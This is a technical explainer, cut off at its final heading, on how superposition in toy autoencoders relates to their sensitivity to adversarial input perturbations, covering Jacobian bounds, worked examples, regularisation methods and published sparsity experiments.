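# Superposition and adversarial sensitivity in trained autoencoders

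## Autoencoders, superposition and adversarial perturbations

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder maps the input x to a hidden vector h, and a decoder maps h back to a reconstruction x′. Engineers use autoencoders to compress data or prepare it for another model, and since about 2023 researchers have also used them to interpret other networks. Autoencoders are also convenient for studying a suspected weakness of neural networks in general. If a network stores more properties of its input than its hidden layer has dimensions, those properties must overlap, and an attacker who knows how they overlap can choose a small change to the input that does unusually large damage.

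Training minimises the reconstruction loss, usually the squared error (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² summed over coordinates and over the data. A perfect copy gives a loss of zero but doesn't require compression. MIT's *Autoencoders* (2024), a chapter of course notes, points out that if the hidden layer is as wide as the input, the encoder and decoder can both be the identity function. A hidden layer narrower than the input (a bottleneck) prevents this, because the network can no longer carry every coordinate through separately and has to find a shorter description. The notes show images of handwritten digits compressed to two numbers each, with images of the same digit close together.

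If an autoencoder's encoder and decoder are both linear, the best solution keeps the same subspace as principal component analysis, which is spanned by the few directions along which the data vary most, and loses whatever lies outside it. Adding one simple nonlinearity to the decoder considerably changes what the bottleneck discards.

### Features that share dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) supplied most of the vocabulary for what happens then. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at some position in an image or a mention of a particular person in a text. They admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find, and treat a feature as a property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron.

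Networks usually seem to represent features as directions. If feature i has strength xᵢ and direction wᵢ, the hidden vector is the sum x₁w₁ + … + xₙwₙ, or h = Wx, where W is the matrix with columns w₁ to wₙ. To read feature j back, one takes the inner product of h with wⱼ:

wⱼ·h = |wⱼ|² xⱼ + Σ (wⱼ·wᵢ) xᵢ, summing over all i other than j.

The first term is the wanted signal. The sum is interference from other active features in the readout of feature j, and it is zero only if wⱼ is orthogonal to all of their directions.

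In m dimensions, at most m directions can be mutually orthogonal, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with m. A network can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, because features that are rarely active rarely interfere.

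The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the encoder computes h = x₁ − x₂. The decoder multiplies h by each direction and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU, or rectified linear unit). If only feature 1 is active, the input (1, 0) gives h = 1, the products are 1 and −1, and the reconstruction is (1, 0). If only feature 2 is active, the input (0, 1) gives h = −1 and is also reconstructed exactly. But if both are active, the input (1, 1) gives h = 0 and a reconstruction of (0, 0), the same as for an input with no active features. Weaker overlaps cause smaller errors. For example, (0.8, 0.3) is reconstructed as (0.5, 0).

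Whether the two features should share a dimension depends on how often they are active. Suppose each is active independently with probability p and, when active, takes a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Sharing the dimension then gives an expected squared error of p²/3, all of it from inputs on which both features are active. Giving the dimension to feature 1 and always outputting the average value for feature 2 gives an error equal to feature 2's variance, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 its error is about a ninth as large. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this two-feature problem, varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, and found that the best solution switches abruptly between dropping a feature and storing the two in opposite directions.

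### The toy autoencoder

The general version, with n features and m < n hidden dimensions, is the toy autoencoder:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a vector of learned biases, one per output. The decoder uses the transpose of the encoder's matrix, so the model stores and reads each feature along the same direction. (Elhage and colleagues mostly describe the set-up as projecting a vector down and recovering it, and mention the word autoencoder only in a footnote.) The data are synthetic. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The features are known because each input coordinate is one by construction. The loss is the squared error, with feature i weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

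The ReLU does most of the work here. Without it, Elhage and colleagues show, the loss behaves like

Σ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)², the second sum running over all pairs i ≠ j.

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second increases with every overlap, whatever its sign, and by enough that a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU and a single feature i active at full strength, the overlap term for output j becomes Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative interference then adds nothing to this term, because the ReLU sets it to zero. Small positive interference also adds nothing if bⱼ is negative and at least as large in magnitude.

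For example, at 90% sparsity the toy autoencoder stores five features in two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon. With directions of length 1, each feature has an inner product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative values and a bias of −0.31 cancels the 0.31s. But the same bias lowers the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69. The network can correct this by lengthening the directions. With a squared length of about 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the active feature outputs 1 again and its neighbours still output 0.

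This idealised pentagon still has two defects. A feature with a true value of 0.5 is reconstructed as only 0.28. And if both neighbours of an absent feature are fully active, each contributes 0.45 and the bias cancels only one contribution, so the absent feature is reconstructed as 0.45 instead of 0. The negative bias relies on interference staying small, which is likely for sparse inputs that nobody has tampered with.

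Elhage and colleagues measure superposition in a toy autoencoder by features per dimension, which is the squared Frobenius norm of W (the sum of its squared entries) divided by m. A feature that the network represents has |wᵢ|² near 1 and one that it ignores has |wᵢ|² near 0, so the squared norm roughly counts the represented features. The two-feature example has a value of 2. The count is only approximate, since the pentagon's value rises from 2.5 with directions of length 1 to 3.6 after the lengthening, even though the network represents the same five features.

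### Sparse autoencoders are a different object

In a real network nobody knows the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. Researchers record the activations h of some layer in the network under study, and then train a separate autoencoder to reconstruct those recordings. If the layer has width m, the SAE has M hidden units, called latents, with M much larger than m. With the symbols adapted, the form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give is

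f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

where σ is an activation function, f holds the latents, and each column of W_dec is a direction in the activation space of the network under study. The hope is that these columns line up with that network's features. Since the hidden layer is wider than the input, width no longer forces compression. Sparsity has to do it instead: training pushes the SAE to reconstruct each h from only a few active latents. The number active on a given input is the L0.

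The designs differ in how they keep L0 low.

- The original SAEs use ReLU and add an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, to the reconstruction loss. The penalty falls on the size of a latent as well as on its being active, so it shrinks the values of latents that ought to be on.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied at a scale of 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4, keeps the K largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 directly and needs no penalty.
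- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold θ. A value below θ becomes zero and a value above it passes through unchanged.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues propose JumpReLU to address the same problem that appears in the pentagon. A plain ReLU lets weak false activations through, and a bias strong enough to remove them also shrinks the true ones. JumpReLU's threshold removes the false activations without shrinking the true ones. But it makes the activation discontinuous, so an arbitrarily small change in h can move a latent just under its threshold from 0 to θ. Under TopK, an equally small change can replace one active latent with another.

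"Autoencoder" refers here to two kinds of network. A toy autoencoder compresses n known features into fewer dimensions, and the superposition is in its own hidden layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) maps m activations from another network to a larger number of latents in order to undo the superposition in that network. One question is whether superposition makes the network that contains it sensitive to small changes in its input. A separate question is whether the SAE used to read that network is itself sensitive, so that a small change to the input alters which latents activate. The answers can differ. For example, a language model might give the same reply to two inputs while the latents change, or the reverse. Some experiments also use an SAE to measure superposition in a network under attack, and those bear on the question about the network.

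### Attacks and budgets

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an adversarial example as an input that closely resembles an original sample but changes the model's prediction. The standard example is an image that people still recognise but a classifier mislabels. The adversarial perturbation, δ, is the difference between the two inputs, and the budget, ε, is its largest permitted size. An autoencoder does not predict a label, so researchers measure damage by how much the reconstruction loss rises or the output changes, and for an SAE by how much the latents change. Adversarial sensitivity is the damage caused by the worst perturbation within the budget.

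The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An L∞ budget of ε therefore lets the attacker move every coordinate by ε at once, which over n coordinates gives a perturbation of L2 length ε√n, so the same ε can allow very different attacks under the two norms. In the two-feature example with x = (1, 0), h = 1 and ε = 0.1, an attacker with an L2 budget does best by lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by about 0.07 each, which reduces h to 0.86. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can change both by the full 0.1, which reduces h to 0.8. If the dimension represented only feature 1, h would fall only to 0.9 under either budget.

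With more features, the attacker needs a method for finding the perturbation. Most attacks in this field are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the weights and can compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input. A one-step gradient attack uses the whole budget ε to move the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest to first order. The perturbation is εg/|g| for L2 and ε sign(g) for L∞, with the sign taken entry by entry. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and returns to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step leaves it. PGD is usually stronger because the gradient changes as the input moves.

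Gradient attacks can fail because a ReLU's gradient is zero when the ReLU is off. Elhage and colleagues found these attacks difficult on extremely sparse inputs, for which the toy autoencoder's output ReLUs are off 99% of the time. If an attack fails because it finds no direction to move in, that is only weak evidence that no harmful direction exists.

Adversarial training generates attacked inputs during training and trains the model on them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, minimise a typical objective, αL(x) + (1 − α)L(x_adv), where L is the ordinary loss, x_adv is the attacked version of x, and α = 0.5 gives clean and attacked inputs equal weight. NIST lists adversarial training among the most promising defences but notes that it reduces accuracy.

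Gorton and Lewis also explain how an attack could use superposition. If a perturbation changes each feature i by δᵢ, interference shifts the readout of feature j by the sum of δᵢ(wⱼ·wᵢ) over i ≠ j. Under random noise, the terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel. An attacker who knows W can choose the sign of each δᵢ so that all the terms have the same sign and their sum overcomes a bias that would have suppressed any one of them alone.

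Elhage and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 that adversarial perturbations exploit this interference, and that a network therefore becomes more vulnerable as it packs more features into each dimension. They hesitated to speculate about how far superposition is responsible for adversarial examples in practice, since compelling theories explain such examples without it.

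## What the encoder Jacobian and the training loss imply

Linear algebra is enough to test much of that hypothesis in the toy autoencoder, because the model's response to a small perturbation has a simple formula. Calculations below without a named source follow from the definitions and are not published results.

### From a perturbation to a loss

The encoder Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden vector h with respect to the input x. Since h = Wx, it is W for every input. The end-to-end Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the reconstruction x′, and it does depend on the input, because a ReLU that is off doesn't respond to small changes. Call a ReLU that is on an open gate, and let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each open gate and a 0 for each closed one. Then

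J = DWᵀW

If gate j is open, the entry for output j and input i is wⱼ·wᵢ, so J consists of the same inner products that produce interference. The biases matter only because they affect which gates are open.

Let r = x′ − x be the residual, so that ‖r‖² is the loss on the clean input. As long as no gate opens or closes, a perturbation δ moves the output by exactly Jδ. The squared distance between the new output and the clean input is then

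‖r + Jδ‖² = ‖r‖² + 2r·Jδ + ‖Jδ‖²

The gain of a perturbation is the length of the output change divided by the length of δ. The largest possible gain is σ, the largest singular value of J, so within an L2 budget ε the output can move by at most εσ. That gives an upper limit on the loss. For a lower limit, suppose the attacker spends the whole budget along the direction that J stretches most. Both δ and −δ are available, and for one of them the middle term is not negative. So the worst loss within the budget satisfies

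‖r‖² + ε²σ² ≤ worst loss ≤ (‖r‖ + εσ)²

For example, if ‖r‖ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the clean loss is 0.01 whether the gain is 1 or 2, but the worst loss is between 0.02 and 0.04 for a gain of 1 and between 0.05 and 0.09 for a gain of 2. Where the worst loss falls in each range depends on whether the existing error points the same way as the change the attacker can cause.

These limits assume that the gates stay fixed. A looser bound holds even when they change. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the output moves by at most ‖WᵀWδ‖, which is at most ε times the largest squared singular value of W. If all gates are open, J = WᵀW and σ equals that squared singular value.

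### Superposition sets a minimum gain

W has m singular values, counting any zeros, and their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm of W. Their average is therefore ‖W‖²/m, which is features per dimension. The largest is at least the average:

largest squared singular value of W ≥ features per dimension

The largest squared singular value of W equals the number of features per dimension when all m singular values are equal. The columns of W then form a tight frame, which means roughly that the feature directions cover the hidden space evenly. Precisely, the sum of (wᵢ·u)² over all features is the same for every unit vector u. The corners of a regular polygon form a tight frame in the plane, and so does a set of orthogonal unit vectors, one per dimension. If the directions are uneven, the largest squared singular value is higher than the number of features per dimension. For example,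 five unit features in two dimensions always have 2.5 features per dimension, but the largest squared singular value is 5 if they all lie along one line.

So with all gates open, the end-to-end gain is at least the number of features per dimension. Sparse inputs open only a few gates, and fewer open gates mean a smaller gain. If only gate j is open, J has a single nonzero row and the gain is the length of that row:

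gain on output j = √( Σ (wⱼ·wᵢ)² ), summing over all i including j

A unit-length feature that doesn't overlap with any others has a gain of 1. For n unit-length features in m dimensions, the average squared gain is at least n/m, however the features are arranged. (The squared entries of WᵀW sum to the sum of the fourth powers of W's singular values, which is at least n²/m.) Rearranging the features can make one output less exposed and another more exposed, but the average squared gain stays above 1 whenever there are more features than dimensions.

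### The pentagon and the antipodal pair

Suppose five unit-length features lie at the corners of a regular pentagon and only the first output is on. The first feature's inner products with the five features, including itself, are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Their squares add up to 2.5, so the best L2 attack has a gain of √2.5, about 1.58. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker adds about 0.063 to the first feature and 0.020 to each neighbour, and subtracts 0.051 from each of the two opposite features, which raises the output by 0.158. Without superposition, the attacker would use the whole budget on the first feature, and the output would rise by 0.1.

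For an L∞ attacker, the gain is the sum of the absolute inner products, about 3.24, again compared with 1 without superposition. If features must be non-negative and the other four are absent, an L2 attacker can't lower the two opposite features to raise the output, so the gain falls to 1.09. But the attacker can lower the output with a gain of 1.52 by reducing the active feature and adding a little of the two opposite ones.

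The lengthened pentagon of the previous section is somewhat worse, because inner products grow with squared length and its squared length of 1.45 raises the gain from 1.58 to 2.29. But its bias of −0.45 protects absent features. On an all-zero input, every readout must rise by 0.45 before its gate opens, which takes a budget of about 0.2 at a gain of 2.29. Smaller perturbations don't change the output. This protection disappears when one feature is fully active, because its two neighbours are then exactly at their thresholds and any further increase in their readouts changes the output.

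Two features in opposite directions on one dimension (an antipodal pair) have 2 features per dimension. With both gates open,

J = WᵀW = [1, −1; −1, 1]

and the gain is 2, since raising one input and lowering the other by the same amount moves both outputs. If one gate closes, one row of J becomes zero and the gain drops to √2, about 1.41. And with zero biases one gate is always closed, because the readouts are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ and can't both be positive. The pair therefore never shows its full gain of 2. A pentagon with zero biases can have up to three gates open at once, for a gain of up to 2.13. This difference may be part of the reason why Gorton and Lewis measured a dip in vulnerability among models with antipodal pairs.

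The best attack on one output may not be the best attack on the total error. Gorton and Lewis raise this point about the method of Elhage and colleagues, who construct the optimal attack on each output separately and keep the most damaging one. In a tight frame with all gates open, an optimal attack on one output is also optimal for the total error, because every perturbation that reaches the outputs at full strength has the same gain. In a less even arrangement, the best attack on the most exposed output can be a poor attack on the total error.

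### Why training leaves the gain high

The training loss depends on interference as it occurs in the data. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and when active has mean zero and mean square 1/3 (for example, it is uniform between −1 and 1). Before any ReLU, the expected squared interference in the readout of feature j is

(p/3) · Σ (wⱼ·wᵢ)², summing over i ≠ j

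Gorton and Lewis use n = 100 features and m = 20 hidden dimensions. If the features are unit-length and form a tight frame, the squared dot products of one feature with all the others sum to 100/20 − 1 = 4. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the expected squared interference is about 0.013 per output. An attacker can change the same output by a squared amount of 5ε², of which 4ε² comes from interference and ε² from the feature itself.

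Ordinary interference and the squared gain depend on nearly the same sum, but only ordinary interference also depends on how often features occur. If every feature became ten times rarer, ordinary interference would fall to 0.0013, while the squared gain would still be 5. Separating rarer features therefore reduces the training loss less, although it would help just as much against an attack.

The figures 0.013 and 5 have different units, so their ratio doesn't measure how much worse an attack is than ordinary data. An attack and ordinary data cause equal interference when the attack budget ε is about 0.05. Gorton and Lewis set ε to a tenth of the average input length, which shrinks as features get rarer. In this example the root-mean-square input length is 0.58, so ε is 0.058 and the worst squared change is about 0.017, close to the 0.013 from ordinary data. At this budget, the attacker's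 advantage is mostly that they can produce the interference on demand, on an output of their choice.

A perturbation of length ε in a random direction changes the readout by an expected squared amount of 5ε²/100, a hundredth of the worst case of 5ε². Without superposition, the values are ε²/100 and ε², so the ratio is still 100, which is the number of input dimensions. Superposition multiplies both values by 5 and leaves their ratio unchanged, so a large gap between the effects of random noise and attacks is not in itself evidence of superposition.

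The ReLU further reduces the loss from ordinary interference. The LessWrong post *alternative models of superposition* considers five features that are each active 5% of the time. About 20% of inputs then have exactly one active feature, and about 2% have more than one. When only one feature is active, a well-placed bias can remove all the interference, so most of the loss comes from the 2% of inputs with several active features. The false output of up to 0.45 in the trained pentagon occurs only when both neighbours of an absent feature are active, which happens on at most 0.25% of inputs. An error that rare adds little to the average loss, so the gradient for correcting it is weak.

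Gorton and Lewis offer a similar intuition, in which ordinary training minimises average interference over the data, whereas adversarial training minimises the largest expected interference over inputs outside the usual distribution. They do not present this as a derivation, and they note that the real optimisation is considerably more complex.

### How much loss superposition saves

If superposition reduced the loss only slightly, a small penalty on the gain would remove it. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on the reduction for a close variant of the toy autoencoder. The model is x′ = φ(WᵀWx), where φ raises each readout to an odd power k. It has no bias, all features are equally important, and each feature is active independently with probability p and has a symmetric distribution around zero. The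 reduction is the expected loss of a network that always outputs zero minus the expected loss with the best W.

Without superposition, the best saving is of order pm, because each of the m dimensions can serve one feature that is active a fraction p of the time. A linear network does no better even if its features overlap. With superposition, an activation power k and more than mᵏ features, the best saving is, up to constants,

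- at least the smaller of pmᵏ and m·p^(1/k)
- at most pmᵏ

For very sparse features (p below about 1/mᵏ), both limits are of order pmᵏ, so superposition multiplies the saving by about mᵏ⁻¹. With a cubic activation and 20 hidden dimensions, this factor is 400, and there is room for 8,000 features instead of 20. Because the constants are unknown, the factor shows only how the saving scales, and a particular network's saving may differ.

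For less sparse features, the upper and lower limits differ. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove a further upper limit of order m that holds if the features' distribution is strongly log-concave, as a Gaussian is and a uniform distribution is not. With k = 3, m = 20 and p = 1%, and again ignoring constants, superposition then multiplies the saving by between about 22 and 100. Their numerical optimisations, with 10 and 15 hidden dimensions and 6,000 features, agree with the theory at small p but do not show which limit is closer at larger p.

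The upper bound pmᵏ comes from counting. The k-th power of a readout is a linear function of the mᵏ k-fold products of the hidden coordinates, so the nonlinear decoder behaves like a linear one with mᵏ dimensions. The lower bound comes from using finite fields to construct mᵏ unit vectors whose overlaps are all at most a constant divided by √m. The activation raises each overlap to the k-th power and the loss then squares it, so each term is of order 1/mᵏ and the sum of mᵏ such terms is at most a constant.

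The same construction is very vulnerable to an attacker who targets the readouts before the activation. It has mᵏ unit features in m dimensions, so by the averaging argument above, the squared gain on a readout is on average at least mᵏ⁻¹, the same factor by which the saving grows. In the cubic example with 20 dimensions, a readout would have a gain of about 20, compared with 1 for an isolated feature. The cubic activation suppresses most of this change for absent features, because the slope of t³ is zero at t = 0, but passes it on for active features.

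Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds such structured solutions. Their assumptions also exclude the original toy autoencoder, which has a ReLU, biases and non-negative inputs. Still, the theorem establishes that the squared error strongly favours superposition in one simple model.

Mean squared error can favour superposition in networks that only store and retrieve features. In the two-feature example in the previous section, superposition gives lower squared error whenever p is below 4/7, and the theorem extends this advantage to thousands of features. Linda, a LessWrong author who trained toy networks to run more small circuits than they had hidden neurons, argues that mean squared error does not push networks towards superposition, and that some apparent superposition is left over from random initialisation. This may be right for networks that compute with their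 features rather than only storing and retrieving them.

### Two definitions of the attacked loss

So far the attacked output has been compared with the clean input x. One can also compare it with the perturbed input x + δ, which is what the network actually received. The error is then

r + Jδ − δ = r + (J − I)δ

where I is the identity matrix, and the largest singular value of J − I takes over the role of σ. The first definition treats δ as corruption that the autoencoder should remove. The second treats it as a real change that the autoencoder should reproduce. Gorton and Lewis write the attacked loss as L(x + εδ), which on a literal reading is the second definition, though they don't spell out the target.

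The choice affects the argument that models without superposition are perfectly robust. The argument is that such a model processes each feature independently, so its Jacobian is the identity. Any change to an input would then appear only in the matching output, leaving the error unchanged.

Under the first definition this is false. An identity Jacobian has a gain of 1, and a perfect copy of a perturbed input differs from the clean input by the whole perturbation. Under the second definition the argument works only if the network has at least as many dimensions as features and its ReLUs stay active, since a ReLU can't reproduce an input that the attacker has pushed below zero. A toy autoencoder with fewer dimensions than features can avoid superposition only by dropping some features. The diagonal entry of J for a dropped feature is 0 instead of 1, so if the attacker increases that feature,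 its output doesn't change and the error grows by the full amount.

No bottleneck has zero gain under the second definition. W has m rows, so the input can change in at least n − m independent directions without changing h. A perturbation along such a direction has a gain of 0 under the first definition and 1 under the second. Elhage and colleagues base their formal test for superposition on the existence of these directions, and say that a linear representation exhibits superposition when WᵀW is not invertible. The test should include only represented features, because a dropped feature also makes the matrix non-invertible.

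The largest gains for unit-length features are:

| Model | Compared with clean input | Compared with perturbed input |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature has its own dimension, all gates open | 1 | 0 |
| Two features, one dimension, one feature dropped | 1 | 1 |
| Antipodal pair, one gate open | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Pentagon, one gate open | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Pentagon, all gates open (needs positive biases) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

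The two gains agree in the third and fourth rows because they are always equal when one gate is open and the features have unit length. The attacks differ, however. Against the antipodal pair with feature 1 active, the best attack under the first definition lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount. Under the second, lowering x₁ adds no error because the output changes to match, so the attacker uses the whole budget to raise x₂. This lowers output 1 through interference, and output 2 does not register the new feature.

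Equal gains can still produce very different losses because the loss also depends on the residual. Gorton and Lewis report vulnerability relative to a model that has no superposition, trained on inputs in which every feature is present. Suppose, as an idealisation, that this reference model copies 20 of its 100 features perfectly and outputs the average value for the other 80. With features uniform between 0 and 1, its clean loss, summed over outputs, is about 6.67, and a tenth of the typical input length is about 0.58. Under the first definition, an attack can only disturb the 20 copied features, which had no error before the attack, and the loss rises by 5% to 7.0. Under the second definition, the attacker pushes the 80 dropped features further from their averages, which adds to the existing error, and the loss rises by 50% to about 10.0. These two losses equal the lower and upper limits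 given at the start of this section.

That 50% arises because the attacker enlarges a feature that the model ignores, not because of interference. The first definition has the opposite fault, since it counts faithful copying as damage. A study of superposition should therefore state its target. Ideally, it should also report the change in outputs whose own inputs the attacker left alone, because only interference can cause that change.

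### When the gradient is uninformative

Under the first definition, the gradient of the loss at the clean input is 2Jᵀr, which is proportional to the residual r. If the network reconstructs an input perfectly, both r and the gradient are zero, regardless of the gain.

The trained pentagon shows how misleading this is. With one feature fully active and the others absent, the clean loss and gradient are both zero. Yet an attack with a budget of 0.1 can lower the active output by 0.23, which raises the loss to about 0.05. If r is tiny but nonzero, a one-step attack scales the gradient up to the full budget, but the attack's direction depends on the small remaining error and may be far from the direction that J stretches most.

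The remedy is to start from a random perturbation δ₀. The gradient is then 2Jᵀ(r + Jδ₀), or approximately 2JᵀJδ₀ when r is negligible. Multiplying by JᵀJ scales the component of δ₀ along each right singular vector of J by the square of the corresponding singular value, so the result leans towards the most damaging direction. Power iteration repeats this multiplication to find a matrix's largest singular value. Gorton and Lewis in effect do one iteration when they add a small amount of noise, to avoid what they call gradient issues, and then take one gradient step.

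How close one step comes to the worst case depends on J. If only one gate is open, J has a single nonzero row and one step finds the best direction exactly, up to sign. One step is also enough in a tight frame with all gates open. But suppose that J has one singular value of 2 and nineteen of 1, and that δ₀ has equal components along all twenty directions. The attack's gain is then 1.54 after one step and 1.95 after two. A one-step attack can therefore understate vulnerability in networks whose sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, and PGD is less prone to this.

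Gradients also vanish when every gate is closed, because J is then zero. A random start helps in this case only if it is large enough to open a gate. On an all-zero input, the trained pentagon's bias keeps every gate closed after a small random start. The zero gradient is then accurate for small budgets but uninformative for larger ones.

### Contractive and denoising autoencoders

Researchers knew how to make autoencoders less sensitive long before they connected sensitivity with superposition. Rifai and colleagues introduced the contractive autoencoder in 2011. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) describes its training as minimising the reconstruction loss plus a penalty, λ times the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder Jacobian, so that small changes in the input have little effect on the hidden representation.

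In the toy autoencoder the encoder Jacobian is W, and the penalty becomes

λ‖W‖² = λ · m · (features per dimension)

With a linear encoder, the contractive penalty applies directly to the usual measure of superposition and is identical to ordinary weight decay on W. The contractive penalty and weight decay differ when the encoder is nonlinear, because the Jacobian then depends on the input.

Its effect is easiest to see for a single feature with its own dimension and a linear readout. Let q be the squared length of the feature's direction and v the feature's mean square over all inputs, including those on which it is absent. The network minimises (1 − q)²v + λq, and the best choice is

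q = 1 − λ/(2v), or 0 if λ is greater than 2v

The penalty per unit of squared length is the same for every stored feature, but a rare feature has a small v and so contributes little to the reconstruction. With λ = 0.001 and features whose mean square is 1/3 when active, a feature active 10% of the time keeps 98.5% of its strength, and one active 1% of the time keeps 85%. The network systematically underestimates the features it keeps and drops those active less than 0.15% of the time. Rare features are the ones that superposition makes it possible to store, so the penalty removes what superposition gained.

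However, the penalty doesn't depend on whether features overlap. It is 2λ for two unit features whether they are orthogonal or antipodal. Scaling a whole pentagon down to q = 0.85 reduces its one-gate gain from 1.58 to 1.34, but an isolated feature's gain falls in the same proportion, to 0.85, so the pentagon is as exposed relative to an isolated feature as it was before.

Autoencoders with separate encoder and decoder weights can also reduce the contractive penalty by rescaling those weights. Dividing a linear encoder's weights by 10 and multiplying the decoder's by 10 reduces the penalty by a factor of 100 without changing the end-to-end Jacobian. Tied weights, as in the toy autoencoder, prevent this.

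A denoising autoencoder adds random noise to each training input and learns to reconstruct the clean version. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* contrasts the two methods: denoising perturbs the input explicitly, whereas the contractive penalty discourages sharp changes in the learned features without perturbing anything. For noise η with mean zero and variance τ² in each coordinate, and as long as no gate changes,

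expected loss = ‖r‖² + τ²‖J‖²

where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. So denoising also amounts to a penalty on a Jacobian, but on the end-to-end one, whose entries are the overlaps themselves. With one gate open, an antipodal pair has a squared norm of 2 and an isolated feature has 1. Unlike the contractive penalty, denoising does favour orthogonal features. The clean target is essential to this. If the network had to reproduce the noisy input, J − I would replace J, and training would push the network towards copying the noise.

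Denoising has a drawback similar to that of the contractive penalty. For one feature with a linear readout, the best squared length is q = v/(v + τ²). Noise of standard deviation τ = 0.058 per coordinate halves the squared length of a feature active 1% of the time and reduces that of a feature active 10% of the time by about 9%. A ReLU with a negative bias can do better, because it can suppress small noisy values and keep large ones.

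The Frobenius norm adds up sensitivity over all directions, but an attacker needs only one. For the unit-length pentagon with one gate open, noise with an expected squared length of ε² adds 0.5ε² to the expected loss, while an attack of length ε can add at least 2.5ε². Adversarial training replaces the random η with the worst δ an attack can find. When the residual is small, this changes the penalty from τ²‖J‖² to approximately ε²σ², so training pushes the network to reduce its sensitivity in the one direction an attacker would use. When the residual is not small, the cross term 2r·Jδ is larger than the squared term for small budgets, and adversarial training mainly discourages sensitivity in the directions in which the network is already wrong.

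## Toy autoencoders: measuring sensitivity as superposition grows

The algebra predicts that packing more features into each dimension raises a toy autoencoder's gain. A trained model also has biases, closed gates and an imperfect fit, so experimenters have to measure how much of the predicted sensitivity remains. They vary superposition indirectly by changing the sparsity of the training data, since sparser features lead to more superposition, and then attack each resulting model.

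### The first experiment

Elhage and colleagues begin with the weights that feed the first output. Without superposition, the first row of WᵀW is a 1 followed by zeros. Superposition replaces the zeros with small positive and negative numbers, each of which lets an attacker change the first output through an unrelated input. They point out that more training data would not remove these numbers, because the best solution on unlimited sparse data also uses superposition. The vulnerability is therefore not a result of overfitting.

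To test the idea, they attacked models trained at different sparsities, with an L2 budget of a tenth of the average input length. Gradient descent worked poorly on the sparsest inputs, so they derived the attack from the weights instead. The direction that changes readout i most per unit of length is row i of WᵀW, which gives the perturbation

δ = λ (WᵀW)ᵢ / |(WᵀW)ᵢ|

where λ is its length. For the unit-length pentagon, this is the attack worked out in the previous section, which raises the first feature and its two neighbours and lowers the other two. Every output supplies one candidate of this kind, and Elhage and colleagues kept the candidate that harmed the model's performance most.

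Vulnerability rose sharply as superposition formed, to more than three times its value in a model without superposition. Plotted against sparsity, vulnerability closely follows the number of features per dimension, and Elhage and colleagues describe the two as highly correlated. They don't report a correlation coefficient or the values of n and m for this experiment.

The interference account predicts a close match between adversarial damage and the number of features per dimension. If unit-length features form a tight frame, that number is exactly the squared gain on any one output, so an attack aimed at one output should do damage in proportion to it. But this prediction assumes a fixed attack budget and a small error on clean inputs, and both change with sparsity.

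### A sweep over thirty densities

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment in 2025 with a different main attack and described it more fully. They trained 30 models, each with n = 100 equally important features and m = 20 hidden dimensions. Each model had a different feature density (the probability that a feature is active, 1 − S), with densities spaced exponentially from 1.0 down to 0.1. The average number of active features per input therefore falls from 100 to 10 across the models.

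They first checked that sparsity controls superposition as expected. Features per dimension rises with sparsity and levels off for a while when the models arrange their features in antipodal pairs. Superposition begins when 1/(1 − S), the reciprocal of density, is about 1.7, and the models move beyond antipodal pairs when it is about 4. The first value agrees well with the earlier two-feature calculation, in which sharing a dimension gives the lower error once the density drops below 4/7, where the reciprocal is 1.75.

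For the main result, Gorton and Lewis added a little noise to each input and then took one L2 gradient step, with the perturbation limited to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability increased with sparsity and with features per dimension, apart from a dip near the antipodal arrangement. When they instead used the analytic attack of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99 (p < 0.0001).

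The replication succeeded, but the correlation is less informative than it looks. Both quantities rise fairly steadily along the sweep, and any two that do so will correlate strongly. The tiny p-value shows that they are related, but it can't separate the effect of superposition from that of sparsity, which changed at the same time. The sweep also has only one model at each density, so the results don't show how much vulnerability varies between training runs.

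### What each attack can miss

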